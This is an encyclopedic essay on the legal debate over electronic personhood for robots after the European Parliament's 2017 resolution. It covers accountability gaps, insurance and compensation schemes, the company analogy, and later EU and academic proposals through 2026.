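# The academic debate over electronic personhood for robots after the European Parliament's 2017 resolution

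## The 2017 proposal and what legal personality means

Electronic personhood is the idea that the law should treat some robots or other artificial intelligence (AI) systems as persons, so that someone injured by a machine could sue the machine itself. Academics had discussed the idea for years before it reached a legislature. On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament adopted a resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, which asked the European Commission, the body that drafts European Union legislation, to consider the status for "the most sophisticated autonomous robots". The request took up one sub-paragraph of a long text that also dealt with drones, care robots and jobs.

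Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about that sub-paragraph ever since. They disagree about whether an electronic person would help when an autonomous machine causes harm and no existing person is legally responsible. They also disagree about whether a robot is enough like a company to have the same legal status, and whether a machine could ever deserve that status for its own sake.

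### Legal personality

Legal personality is the status of having rights and duties of one's own under a legal system. If a delivery company's van smashes a shop window, for example, the shopkeeper can sue the company, and the company pays for the window with its own money, even though it has no body or mind. Lawyers call a human being a natural person and a non-human entity with legal personality, such as the delivery company, a juristic person.

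Whether something has legal personality depends on what lawmakers and courts in a given country have decided. Philosophers often use "person" in another sense, for a being that has moral status, meaning that others owe it moral consideration for its own sake. Something can be a person in one sense without being a person in the other. Slave-owning societies denied legal rights to people who were plainly persons in the moral sense, and companies have legal personality although hardly anyone thinks a company can suffer.

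Lawmakers can also grant legal personality in part. A child can own a house but cannot vote. A company in the United States can make contracts and has many constitutional rights, but the Supreme Court has refused it the right against self-incrimination. The International Court of Justice took the same approach in 1949, after the United Nations General Assembly asked whether the UN could bring a claim against a state. The court said it could, because the UN was an international person, but that this did not make it a state or give it the same rights as a state, since its rights and duties depended on its purposes.

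In March 2017, a month after the European vote, New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui river a legal person in a settlement with the river's Māori tribes. A main concern was that nobody should own the river, and two human guardians act in its name. Lawmakers gave the river this status so that people would look after it, not so that they could trade and borrow through it, as with a company. The question of whether a robot should be a legal person is therefore incomplete without a list of the rights and duties that would come with the status. The European Parliament listed only a duty to pay for damage.

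### What the Parliament asked for

The resolution began in the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. Mady Delvaux, a social democrat from Luxembourg, was the rapporteur, the member who drafts a report and guides it through Parliament.

The committee was worried about compensation. As the European Parliament described the existing rules, a victim could recover damages if a robot's harmful act could be traced to a maker, operator, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided it. A 1985 directive also made producers pay for damage from defective products if the victim could prove the defect and the causal link. But a robot that learns from experience might cause harm that nobody foresaw and that the victim could not prove was caused by a defect. Members concluded that, for robots that make autonomous decisions, the traditional rules "would not make it possible to identify the party responsible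 for providing compensation".

They asked the Commission to propose legislation. In paragraph 59 they listed six possible solutions for it to "explore, analyse and consider" when it assessed the impact of that legislation:

- (a) compulsory insurance, which producers or owners of certain robots would take out, as car owners do;
- (b) a compensation fund, which would do more than pay for damage that no insurance covers;
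- (c) limited liability, here meaning a cap on what a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user would owe after contributing to the fund or joining in the insurance;
- (d) a decision between one general fund and a fund for each category of robot, and between a single fee and periodic payments;
- (e) a public register that would link each robot to its fund by a number, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up the contributors and the limits on claims for property damage;
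- (f) "in the long run", the status of electronic persons for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be "responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

The first five options do not require a new kind of legal person, since an insurer or a fund can pay a victim while the robot remains property. Option (f) would make the robot itself a debtor. In the same option, Parliament more loosely suggested "possibly applying" the status wherever robots make decisions autonomously or deal independently with third parties.

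The resolution was not binding. The Parliament was using a treaty power to request legislation, and the Commission could decline if it gave its reasons, according to the Parliament's press release on the vote. Members also wrote in paragraph 56 that, at least for the present, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot".

### From the draft to the adopted text

Delvaux had set out the reasoning behind the status in the draft she put to her committee on 31 May 2016, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016). She argued that the more autonomous robots become, the less they are simple tools in somebody's hands. In her view, ordinary liability rules are then insufficient, and new rules have to settle how far a machine can itself be responsible for what it does. She concluded that it was increasingly urgent to ask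 whether robots should have a legal status, perhaps in a new category beside natural persons, legal persons, animals and objects.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that existing rules are insufficient to the conclusion that the machine itself should be responsible. A legislature can fill a gap in the rules for manufacturers and users by improving those rules. The Parliament left room for this option in the version it adopted. In the corresponding recital (a numbered statement of reasons), it asked whether the ordinary rules are sufficient or whether new ones should clarify the liability of "various actors". But in two later recitals it kept the draft's firmer view that existing law would not cover the new robots.

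Several operative passages changed as well:

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Adopted text, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic persons | Have "specific rights and obligations", including a duty to make good damage | Are "responsible for making good any damage"; no mention of rights; only "in the long run" |
| Compensation fund | Could also take in investments, donations and payments to robots for their services | No mention of payments to robots |
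| A robot's greater autonomy | Lowers the responsibility of other parties | Raises the responsibility of the robot's trainer |

The last row shows an important change. Under the draft's formula, each gain in a robot's autonomy reduces human responsibility, so someone or something else has to take on the missing share, and an electronic person is the obvious candidate. Under the adopted paragraph, greater autonomy and longer training both increase the trainer's responsibility, so no share is left unassigned.

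The committee rewrote option (f). A compromise amendment of 12 January 2017, printed in *European Parliament* on the bioethics site Genethique, already proposed electronic personhood for the longer term and defined it by responsibility for damage.

Delvaux described her aims modestly when the full Parliament debated the report on 15 February. According to the verbatim record, the European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki (debata)* (2017), she began by saying that robots are not human beings and that nobody proposed to equate the two. She named two options for liability: strict liability, a duty to pay for damage regardless of fault, and a "risk management" approach, which places liability on whoever is able to minimise the risk. She told Members that what mattered was that victims received compensation. She did not argue for electronic persons in that speech, and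 in her closing remarks she described the report as an attempt to start a debate.

### The first critics

By then the committee had received a sharp rejection of the idea from Nathalie Nevejans, a legal scholar at the Université d'Artois in France whom it had commissioned to evaluate the draft. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), she called legal personality for robots "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". She finished her manuscript in October 2016, so she was criticizing the May draft, and some of her objections concern words that the committee later removed.

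The clearest example is Nevejans's passage on rights, which asked whether an agricultural robot could demand leave, whether a care robot could insist on a salary before looking after an elderly person, and whether a robot in a hostile environment could refuse to cross dangerous ground. She based these questions on the draft's language about rights and duties and its clause on payments to robots. Neither is in the adopted text, so the questions apply to the draft rather than the 2017 resolution. A narrower objection still applies to the resolution, because a robot that must pay damages needs something to pay with. Option (f) therefore seems to presuppose at least a capacity to hold assets, which is a kind of right, though a much more limited one than those Nevejans described.

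Her other main objections do not depend on the deleted words, so they apply to the adopted option (f) as much as to the draft. She held that insurance, perhaps with a fund, would compensate victims far more effectively, and that a robot cannot take part in legal life without a human being behind it.

The other early critique that later writers often cite came out in 2017, after the vote. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI and its ethics, wrote it with Mihailis Diamantis, a scholar of corporate crime, and Thomas Grant, an international lawyer. They concluded that making AI systems legal persons would be morally unnecessary and legally troublesome.

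The three described the Parliament's resolution in two conflicting ways. They found in the phrase "electronic persons" a "clear intent" to give some machines the status of legal person, yet a few pages later they called the resolution "cautious and non-committal" on the question. The second description fits the wording. Members asked the Commission to consider the implications of several possible solutions, listed electronic personhood last, as option (f), postponed it to the long run, and stated elsewhere that for now a human must be responsible. The first description is right only in that option (f), if the Commission had taken it up, would have created a legal person in the full technical sense, because an entity with its own duty to pay for damage has legal personality by definition.

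Bryson, Diamantis and Grant also drew part of their evidence for a stronger reading from Delvaux's draft of May 2016 rather than the adopted text. They emphasized that the Parliament had called it a "fundamental" question whether robots should possess a legal status, but the adopted recitals do not contain those words.

### The vote and what followed

Members from several parts of the chamber criticized the idea of electronic persons in the debate. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, called it "pure science fiction" because robots are not humans. Gilles Lebreton, of the far-right Europe of Nations and Freedom group, objected that it would free manufacturers and users from all responsibility. Jiří Pospíšil, a Czech conservative, said that European law had managed for two thousand years with natural and legal persons, and he did not want to add a third kind so lightly. Charanzová's objection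 treats the legal and moral senses of "person" as the same. Evelyn Regner, an Austrian social democrat, gave the standard reply when another member raised a similar point: companies have legal personality too, and the report plainly treats robots as machines. That reply does not answer Lebreton's objection, which concerns who ends up paying.

Marijana Petir, a Croatian member, had proposed amendments against the new status and urged colleagues to support them, but the clause stayed in the text that the Parliament adopted the next day.

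The size of the majority is uncertain because the Parliament has published two counts. Its press release gave 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, and Agence Europe's news report *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* has the same figures. *Civil law rules on robotics*, the summary in the Parliament's online database of procedures, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. Parltrack, a site that compiles the Parliament's procedure files, repeats that summary word for word and so adds no independent support. On either count, just over three quarters of those who voted for or against were in favour.

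Agence Europe reported that Delvaux was nonetheless disappointed with a "coalition of the right" that had refused an open debate, after Members rejected her call to consider a universal basic income. Electronic personhood, her most ridiculed proposal, stayed in the resolution, although she had defended basic income at far greater length in the chamber.

The Commission showed little interest in electronic personhood. Carlos Moedas, the commissioner who spoke in the debate, listed the product safety and data protection laws that already applied to robots and said the Commission was reviewing the product liability directive. According to the record of the European Parliament, he wanted broader consultation before deciding whether new legislation was needed, and he did not mention electronic persons in either speech. In 2018, outside experts signed an open letter urging the Commission to reject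 the idea, and in 2019 a group that the Commission had convened on liability found it unnecessary.

The Parliament abandoned the idea of electronic personhood in a resolution on civil liability for artificial intelligence, adopted on 20 October 2020. The rapporteur was Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who had also spoken in the 2017 debate. Members stated that giving AI systems legal personality was unnecessary because the harm such systems cause is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. They asked the Commission instead to make the operators of high-risk systems strictly liable and require them to carry insurance.

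## Whether an electronic person would close the accountability gap

The main practical argument for electronic persons is that autonomous robots will open an accountability gap: they will cause harm for which the law can make no existing person answer. The European Parliament never set this argument out in one place, but recitals AB to AI of its 2017 resolution contain most of the parts:

1. A robot that learns from its own experience will sometimes act in ways that nobody could foresee.
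2. If nobody could foresee the act, no human was negligent in failing to prevent it.
3. The victim cannot prove that the robot had a defect, so the producer does not have to pay either.
4. The victim therefore goes without compensation.
5. The robot should be liable for the damage itself.

The last step comes from option (f), not from the recitals.

### How large the gap is

Learning systems do behave unpredictably, but this is less of an obstacle to finding someone at fault than the recitals suggest. Courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm that occurred. An owner who cannot predict which way a delivery robot will turn at a given corner may still know that such robots sometimes run into people. An owner can also be negligent long before the accident. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), the Expert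 Group on Liability and New Technologies, a panel of outside experts convened by the Commission, proposed that operators have duties to choose the right system for the task, monitor it and maintain it. An operator who neglects those duties is at fault even if nobody expected the robot's final movement.

A victim does not always have to prove negligence. In recital AD, Members of the European Parliament noted that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could already be strictly liable for what a robot does. In recital AH, they gave a reason for thinking this insufficient, but it concerns only product liability, where the victim has to prove a defect. If an owner or operator is strictly liable, the victim has to prove only the damage and its cause.

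A better reason is that strict liability in Europe is patchy. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies found that some countries have broad rules or extend existing ones by analogy, while others impose strict liability only in a few narrow situations. It typically covers physical harm to people and property but not purely financial loss. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car can therefore probably rely on the ordinary rules for motor vehicles, but someone who loses savings through a trading program probably has to prove that someone was at fault.

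Proving a defect is the hardest part for victims, and the recitals' argument is strong on this point. Nevejans replied that some of the damage would still count as the result of a defect, for instance if the producer gave too little warning of the dangers or fitted poor safety systems. But she conceded that the cause may be hard to establish when a robot teaches itself. The Expert Group proposed to deal with this through the rules of evidence. Producers would have to build in logging where appropriate, and if the logs were missing, the court would presume the facts that the victim needed the logs to prove. If proving a defect was disproportionately difficult or expensive, the producer would have to prove that there was none.

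The Expert Group concluded that existing law gave victims "at least basic protection". It also accepted that some would receive less than if a human or an ordinary machine had injured them, or would face unduly expensive lawsuits. The gap is therefore narrower than the recitals describe, and its size depends on the country and the kind of loss.

### Stronger versions of the argument

Academics had made more careful versions of the argument. In *Bridging the Accountability Gap*, Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle (2010) considered a bug that makes a software agent buy a camera outside the price range its user set. If a court treats the agent as the user's tool, the user's general decision to employ it counts as consent to each purchase, and the seller gets paid. But the user bears the risk of decisions they could not foresee and could hardly control, which might put people off useful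 software. Finding the user may also cost more than the sum in dispute. Part of their complaint is that the wrong person may pay, which is a different problem from nobody paying.

Koops and colleagues thought that existing law worked well enough for the agents of 2010. For the medium term, they considered a limited legal personality with strict liability. The agent would be listed in a public register, earn a small commission on its transactions, and pay for damage from that money, probably with insurance. A human or a company would still answer for any crime. They reported that most scholars at the time expected limited personality to be a good solution sooner or later, particularly for contracts.

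They also repeated a warning from the American lawyer Curtis Karnow that software which changes form and moves between computers may be hard to identify. If nobody can find the agent and the law has released its user from liability, legal personality creates an accountability gap.

Gunther Teubner, a German scholar of private law, pointed out that a company can rid itself of a liability by replacing an employee with software. An employer generally has to pay for wrongs that employees commit at work. Suppose a bank replaces a clerk with software that it has carefully chosen and supervised, and the software makes a mistake that would have been negligent in the clerk. Better evidence would not make the bank liable, because neither the bank nor any employee has done wrong. Teubner (2018), in *Digital Personhood?*, proposed giving software agents limited legal personality so that the software's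 own misbehaviour counts as a breach of duty, for which the company is liable.

Under this proposal the company still pays, so Teubner's software agent needs no money of its own, unlike the electronic person of option (f). Teubner explicitly rejected full legal personality for such systems in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (2018), the longer German article on which that summary is based.

The Expert Group would reach the same result for the bank without creating a new legal person. Under its finding 18, a business that uses autonomous technology in place of a human helper would be liable as if it had used the helper. Courts would compare the machine's performance with that of humans at first, and with that of comparable machines once those outperformed people. Teubner's version keeps the traditional form of employer's liability, which depends on a wrong committed by someone else. A legislature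 that cares mainly about the outcome can enact the Expert Group's rule directly.

Teubner's case is harder to rebut where many algorithms interact and nobody can say which one caused the damage. He suggested that the law should then define a "risk pool" that pays, without looking for a responsible individual. The Expert Group would make several suppliers jointly liable if they had cooperated in providing parts of one product or service and the victim could show that at least one part caused the damage. That rule would not cover damage from the trading programs of rival firms, which interact on a market without their owners cooperating. A risk pool could cover it, but someone would have to decide who pays into the pool, just as legislators would for an ordinary compensation fund.

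Beckers and Teubner open their discussion of responsibility gaps in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct* with an actual lawsuit. The Hong Kong businessman Samathur Li Ki-kan sued an investment broker, Raffaela Costa, for $23 million over the failures of a computer called K1, which was supposed to gauge investors' mood from online sources and predict US stock futures. K1 looked promising in simulations but regularly lost money in real trading, including over $20 million on a single day in February 2018. Li had a human to sue, but in such a case it is hard to show that the human breached a duty when the computer made the predictions. Making K1 itself liable would not have helped him unless K1 had money.

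### Where the money would come from

Critics of option (f) focused on whether it would close the accountability gap. Under Nevejans's alternative, insurance with a possible fund, an insurer can pay the victim before anyone establishes who was responsible, then try to recover the money from the responsible producer, programmer or owner. Members of the Parliament wanted robot insurance to cover every potential responsibility in the chain, unlike motor insurance, which covers human acts and failures. The annex to the resolution lists what they wanted the legislation to contain. In its passage on civil liability, they recommended compulsory insurance by producers and a supplementary fund but did not mention electronic persons.

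Bryson, Diamantis and Grant argued that electronic personhood could leave victims worse off. They expected people to use robots as liability shields by having them carry out legally risky activities, so that the robots would owe the damages. Courts can sometimes pierce the veil and hold the people behind a juristic person liable, but Bryson and her colleagues considered this remedy unreliable.

Their other objection concerns robots that nobody is using to avoid liability. A law could require the maker to put money into a robot's account, but the account could run out, and a judgment against the robot would then have no effect. A human debtor without money still faces other sanctions, from having to apologise to going to prison, but the three wrote that these are unavailable, unsatisfying or ineffective for a robot. They also asked who would represent a robot in court if no human had an interest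 in it.

The Expert Group similarly concluded in finding 8 that autonomous systems do not need legal personality for the purposes of liability. It acknowledged that a legal person could in theory have duties and no rights, but thought this would be useless in practice unless that person had assets. The Group gave the example of a fully autonomous car that is liable in place of its operator. Victims would receive money only if somebody insured the car or gave it assets, and the Group questioned who would do either.

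If the car's assets were too small, victims would try to sue the person who benefited from the car. If the assets were large enough to match existing liability and insurance, the car's legal personality would be a formality. The Group limited its conclusion to liability and took no position on whether, for example, an AI system could sit on a company's board.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot is an electronic person with €100,000 of its own, and its owner is not liable for its debts. If it causes an accident that does €1,000,000 of damage, the victim receives €100,000 and the remaining €900,000 goes unpaid.

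Suppose a company owns ten robots as ordinary property and holds €100,000 for each. If one robot causes €1,000,000 of damage, the company can pay the full amount. If each robot is instead a separate legal person with its own €100,000, the victim can recover only the money of the robot that caused the accident, even though the same owner may control all ten and their total wealth is unchanged.

The arrangement also affects how many accidents happen. Suppose a better sensor costs €50,000 and lowers the chance of the accident from 20% to 10%. It prevents an expected €100,000 of damage (10% of €1,000,000), so it is worth buying. But the robot's fund can never lose more than €100,000, so the sensor saves the fund only an expected €10,000. An owner who pays for the sensor and counts only the fund's losses is €40,000 worse off. The company with ten robots would lose the full €1,000,000 in an accident,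 so it has a reason to buy the sensor.

More generally, let *D* be the damage, *A* the robot's assets (smaller than *D*), *p* the reduction in the probability of an accident and *c* the cost of the precaution. The precaution benefits society if *c* < *pD*, but it saves the owner money only if *c* < *pA*. Here the owner would reject every precaution that costs between €10,000 and €100,000, even though each one is worth more than it costs. The robot would need assets of at least €500,000 to make this sensor worth buying to the owner, and €1,000,000 to compensate the victim in full.

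Compulsory insurance for the full €1,000,000 solves the compensation problem. It can also restore the owner's incentive to install the sensor, if the insurer can check whether the robot has it. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be €200,000 without the sensor and €100,000 with it, so the owner would save €100,000 in premiums by spending €50,000 on the sensor.

But the robot would not need legal personality for this, because its owner could take out the same policy for it as property, as car owners do for their cars. The victim would receive the same sum, the owner would pay the same premium, and the victim could find the insurer through the robot's registration number.

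Some recent authors have defended AI personhood as a way to give the law something it can sanction. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can grant piece by piece, for instance to create a target for sanctions. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that corporations run by AI systems would develop stable goals and respond rationally to legal incentives such as liability. If they are right, a machine need not be indifferent to a judgment in the way Bryson, Diamantis and Grant feared. But in the example, leaving out the sensor is still rational as long as the machine has only €100,000 to lose, however well it reasons.

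### Many robots with the same fault

The company in the example could pay because only one robot had an accident. If all ten ran the same faulty software and failed together, the damage would be €10,000,000, but the company could pay only a tenth of it. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank analysed this problem in a paper posted in November 2026. The abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026).

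Zucca assumes that personhood would give each AI entity its own assets and limited liability, so creditors could not reach its owners' assets. He asks when such a system would still lead people to take the right amount of care. He bases his analysis on three differences between AI entities and ordinary firms.

AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business among many of them, each with very little capital. This makes a minimum capital requirement for each entity ineffective. Zucca finds that the owner keeps most of the liability shield even if each entity covers a few units of activity instead of one.

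Many entities also run on the same model, so a single defect can cause harm through all of them at once. Insurance and pooling work best when accidents are independent, because the many who have no accident in a given year can then pay for the few who do. The model's developer is in the best position to prevent such harm, but according to Zucca, it bears only a small fraction of it under current rules.

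Zucca compares the arrangement to securitization, in which a lender bundles loans and sells the risk to investors. The developer is like the lender, and the victims are like investors who never agreed to buy and cannot price the risk. Lenders have to keep at least 5% of the risk in a securitization. In Zucca's model, the developer would have to keep nearly all of the loss that its users cannot pay. If outsiders cannot observe its safety work, it would have to bear the full harm from its defects.

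The third difference concerns rare disasters. EU insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years. If AI entities had to meet the same standard, a shared failure that happens less than once in 200 years could fall outside the calculation. Preventing it might not lower the required capital, so the developer would get almost no reward.

In Zucca's model, limited liability for AI entities can work if the law adds together the liabilities of all entities under common control, if developers are liable for defects in their models and must hold capital to cover that liability, and if capital rules are judged by the incentives they create as well as by solvency. These conditions return much of the liability to owners and developers, who are already legal persons. A legislature could also create electronic persons without limited liability. The owner would then be liable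 for whatever the robot could not pay, and the victim would gain little from the robot's separate status.

### The law at the end of 2026

European legislators have tried to narrow the gap by changing the duties of existing persons. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* notes that the EU revised its product liability rules in 2024. The new directive, 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It expressly treats software as a product and eases the problem of proof that worried the Parliament in 2017. A court must presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the victim shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The producer can try to rebut the presumption.

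Under the directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French news report. The report gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear its AI agent's losses. An investor in Li's position would therefore still need a claim in contract or proof of fault.

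The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made fault easier to prove in national courts, partly by presuming that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat in the European Parliament, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for new legislation with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that by late October the Parliament's centrist groups were divided over whether to bring liability rules back.

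In a July 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends law reforms in England and Wales, raised the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality to address gaps in liability. It described the option as potentially radical, and the paper made no proposals for reform.

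## Whether robots are enough like companies to share their legal status

The second main argument for electronic persons is that companies have legal personality too, as Evelyn Regner replied in the 2017 debate. The reasoning is that if legislators can let a company own property, make contracts and go to court, they can do the same for a robot. The law professor James Boyle stated the premise in *Is AI on Its Way to Gaining Rights?* (2024): "We already have artificial people with legal personality."

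Scholars traditionally trace the idea behind corporate personhood, the *persona ficta* or fictional person, to Pope Innocent IV, who wrote a commentary on church law in 1250. The idea explained how a monastery could hold rights although it had no soul (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026, *The Rights Monster*).

This history shows that legislators could make a robot a legal person, as Bryson, Diamantis and Grant accepted, but not that they should. Companies have legal personality because it is useful to people. It lets many investors put money into one business, which keeps its property and contracts when they die or sell their shares. The comparison with robots therefore depends on whether a robot with its own assets would be similarly useful, and whether the rules that restrain companies would also restrain robots.

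Some critics accept the likeness and use it to argue against rights for robots. Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, called corporate rights the best analogy for robot rights, but argued that the most important effect of corporate rights has been to undermine the rights of workers, consumers and voters.

### Nevejans's dilemma

Nevejans thought the analogy failed because a company can act in law only through a human who represents it. Without that human, she wrote, it is "a mere empty shell". She argued that if a human acts behind the robot, the electronic person is an elaborate fiction that achieves nothing. Otherwise the robot itself must act in law, which she considered impossible in 2016 and probably for a long time afterwards, because a machine has no consciousness, feelings or will of its own.

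As it stands, her argument about the robot with a human behind it would apply equally to ordinary companies, which also have humans behind them but are not pointless. A better version is that an owner who wants to keep a robot's assets and debts separate can already form a company and transfer the robot to it. The company can then hold the bank account, buy the insurance and answer any lawsuit. A defender of electronic persons therefore has to name something useful that a company with one robot cannot do.

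Her claim about the robot with no human behind it does not distinguish what machines can do from what the law allows. Nevejans asked how anyone could foresee a machine acting in law within 10 to 15 years, the period covered by the draft resolution. Ten years later, an AI agent called Luna hires the employees of a small San Francisco shop and decides on its stock, prices and daily operations, according to Quinn (2026) in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. The shop opened in April 2026 as an experiment. Whether or not Luna is conscious, it can evidently do much of what a human manager does.

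Luna is not a legal person, though, so someone else must be the legal employer of the shop's staff. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that no AI system has legal personality yet, and that responsibility for what a company does remains tied to identifiable humans. Nevejans's doubt about the machines themselves is now much less convincing. She is still right about the law, but option (f) would have changed the law.

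A legal person need not act for itself, either. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki, in *Legal Personhood*, distinguishes active legal persons, such as most adults, from passive ones, such as infants. Other people administer an infant's rights, and nobody holds the infant responsible for what it does. A robot, like the Whanganui river, could be a passive person with a human guardian. But a passive person has rights without responsibility, and the Parliament wanted robots to be responsible for the damage they cause.

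### The open letter of 2018

In March 2018, Nevejans wrote an open letter asking the European Commission not to create electronic persons. The Commission was then preparing its first policy paper on AI. The letter rejected three existing models for a robot's legal status:

- **The natural person.** A robot would acquire human rights, such as rights to dignity and citizenship, and this would conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights.
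- **The company.** A company has humans behind it who represent and direct it, and a robot does not.
- **The trust**, an arrangement in which one person manages property for the benefit of another. The letter described trusts as too complex and no solution to the liability problem, and pointed out that a human trustee would still have to manage the robot.

The objection about human rights, like Nevejans's earlier questions about leave and pay for robots, does not apply to the adopted option (f), because a duty to pay for damage does not entail a right to dignity. The objection about companies repeats one side of Nevejans's dilemma and leaves out robots that do have an owner. A trust still involves a human, which is a drawback only if the aim is to do without one. A trustee who held money for a robot's victims could be useful, although this arrangement would closely resemble the compensation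 fund that the Parliament had already listed as a separate option.

Writers give different numbers of signatories, including 156, 220 and 285, largely because people kept signing. Cuddy's *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* reported more than 150 in April 2018, and RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018) reported 257 for 8 June. The signatories included specialists in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics.

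The signatories did not necessarily share Nevejans's reasons. One, who wrote the RENFORCE Blog post, signed after a seminar at Utrecht University, having concluded that the Parliament should have studied robotics more thoroughly and drafted option (f) more cautiously. At the same seminar, Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU has the power to give robots legal personality.

### Four precedents

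Bryson, Diamantis and Grant examined cases in which governments had created unusual legal persons. Their main cautionary example was the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to control the world tin market. The Council borrowed heavily and could not repay its debts when the price of tin collapsed. Its creditors tried to recover the money from the member states. In 1989 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, rejected their claims because their contracts were with the Council and not with its members. The judges found no rule in English or international law that would make the members pay.

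The United Nations has money but is hard to sue. A 1949 court opinion let it bring claims but included no procedure for bringing claims against it. Half a century passed before it was confirmed that the organisation can be responsible for its own breaches, and Bryson and her colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was still no reliable procedure for suing an international organisation.

They used the Bank for International Settlements to show the confusion a novel legal status can cause. Several governments set it up by treaty in 1930 as both a company with shares and a person in international law. Some doubted that this was legally possible, so the governments also gave the bank a status under Swiss law, although Swiss law did not govern its most important functions. In 2002 an arbitral tribunal still had to decide what kind of entity the bank was.

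The Cayuga, an Indigenous people, had legal personality in New York but not in international law. In the Cayuga case of 1926, an American-British tribunal therefore looked past the group's legal status and considered its individual members. It could do this because the treaty governing the case required it to apply general principles of fairness. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant warned that judges without such a requirement might not be able to do the same.

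The Cayuga case supports veil piercing less than it seems to, because the tribunal looked behind the legal form to help the people there, whereas the victim of a robot would want a court to make the people behind the robot pay. Treaties created the other three entities, and the trouble arose largely because the founders had not settled who could sue them or who would pay their debts. A legislature could settle both questions in advance for robots. The precedents are therefore a good argument against creating electronic persons in a single vague clause, but a weaker one against a detailed statute.

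No statute can make veil piercing work for a robot that nobody controls or profits from. When a court pierces a company's veil, it typically holds liable a shareholder who controlled the company and misused it. Suppose someone funds a robot, gives up all control over it and dies, and the robot injures a pedestrian ten years later. The court would find no one who was directing the robot or profiting from it. The pedestrian might still have an ordinary product liability claim against the manufacturer, but the robot's legal personality would contribute nothing to that claim. Legislators could avoid the problem by requiring every robot to have an owner, but that would bring them back to the robot Nevejans discusses, which has a human behind it.

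### Liability without a human culprit

Gerhard Wagner, a German scholar of liability law, took the company analogy more seriously in *Robot, Inc.* (2019). According to Reyes's summary in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (2021), Wagner weighed making AI directly liable against strict liability for manufacturers and fault-based liability for users. He treated the choice as practical. A robot does not need a mind to owe damages, since a company has none, but it does need assets or insurance to pay them.

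Companies usually get their assets from investors and from trading. A care robot or robotic lawnmower has neither source, so its manufacturer or owner would have to provide the money. An AI agent that runs a shop can earn money, so in this respect it is more like a company than the physical robots the Parliament had in mind.

Making a robot liable could also help victims when its hardware, software and training data come from different firms. The victim could sue the robot, and the firms could then argue over who should pay. But the joint liability the Expert Group proposed for cooperating suppliers would achieve much the same without a new legal person.

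Mihailis Diamantis later used company law differently, proposing in *Employed Algorithms* (2023) that courts treat some of a company's algorithms like its employees. An algorithm would count as employed if the company had substantial control over it and benefited substantially from it. The company would then be liable for the algorithm's actions whenever it would be liable for the same actions by a human employee. The algorithm would have no rights, debts or assets of its own.

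Diamantis's proposal is close to what Teubner and the Expert Group proposed for a bank that replaces a clerk with software, but he also meant it to cover crimes. It fits his 2017 position because the algorithm never becomes a legal person and so cannot absorb the company's liability.

His test is harder to apply when a shop rents an AI agent from a developer. The shop chooses the agent's tasks and keeps the profits, while the developer collects a fee and can change how the agent behaves, so both might count as its employer. That is better for a victim than having no one to sue, but a court would still need a rule for dividing the damages between the shop and the developer. The proposal also assumes that there is an ordinary company to hold liable, with people who lose money or their jobs when it has to pay.

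### Software in control of a company

In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company with no people. As Reyes retells it, the Personless Corporation starts as an ordinary manufacturer with founders, staff and shareholders. Eventually it buys back all its shares, dismisses its employees and leaves management to computers. Dan-Cohen argued that its legal status would hardly change. It could still enforce its contracts and would still have to perform them. If he was right, an existing company does not become the empty shell Nevejans describes when its last human leaves.

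Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in articles from 2014 onwards that existing law already allows something similar. His technique uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American form whose owners are called members and can largely write their own rules:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, which commits the company to act as a piece of software determines.
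3. The person transfers the software and any other assets to the company.
4. The person gives up membership, so that the company has no members left.

In this arrangement, the company owns the property and makes the contracts, while the software, which never becomes a legal person, decides what the company does.

The last step is the obvious weak point. Under the model statute that many American states have followed, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern read this as a default rule that the operating agreement could override. Alternatively, two companies could own each other, so that each has a member but no human owns either. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes on AI, disputed in 2018 that the technique would work, and Bayern defended it the following year. A judge could well conclude that legislators who let owners write their own rules did not mean to let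 them create a company with no owners.

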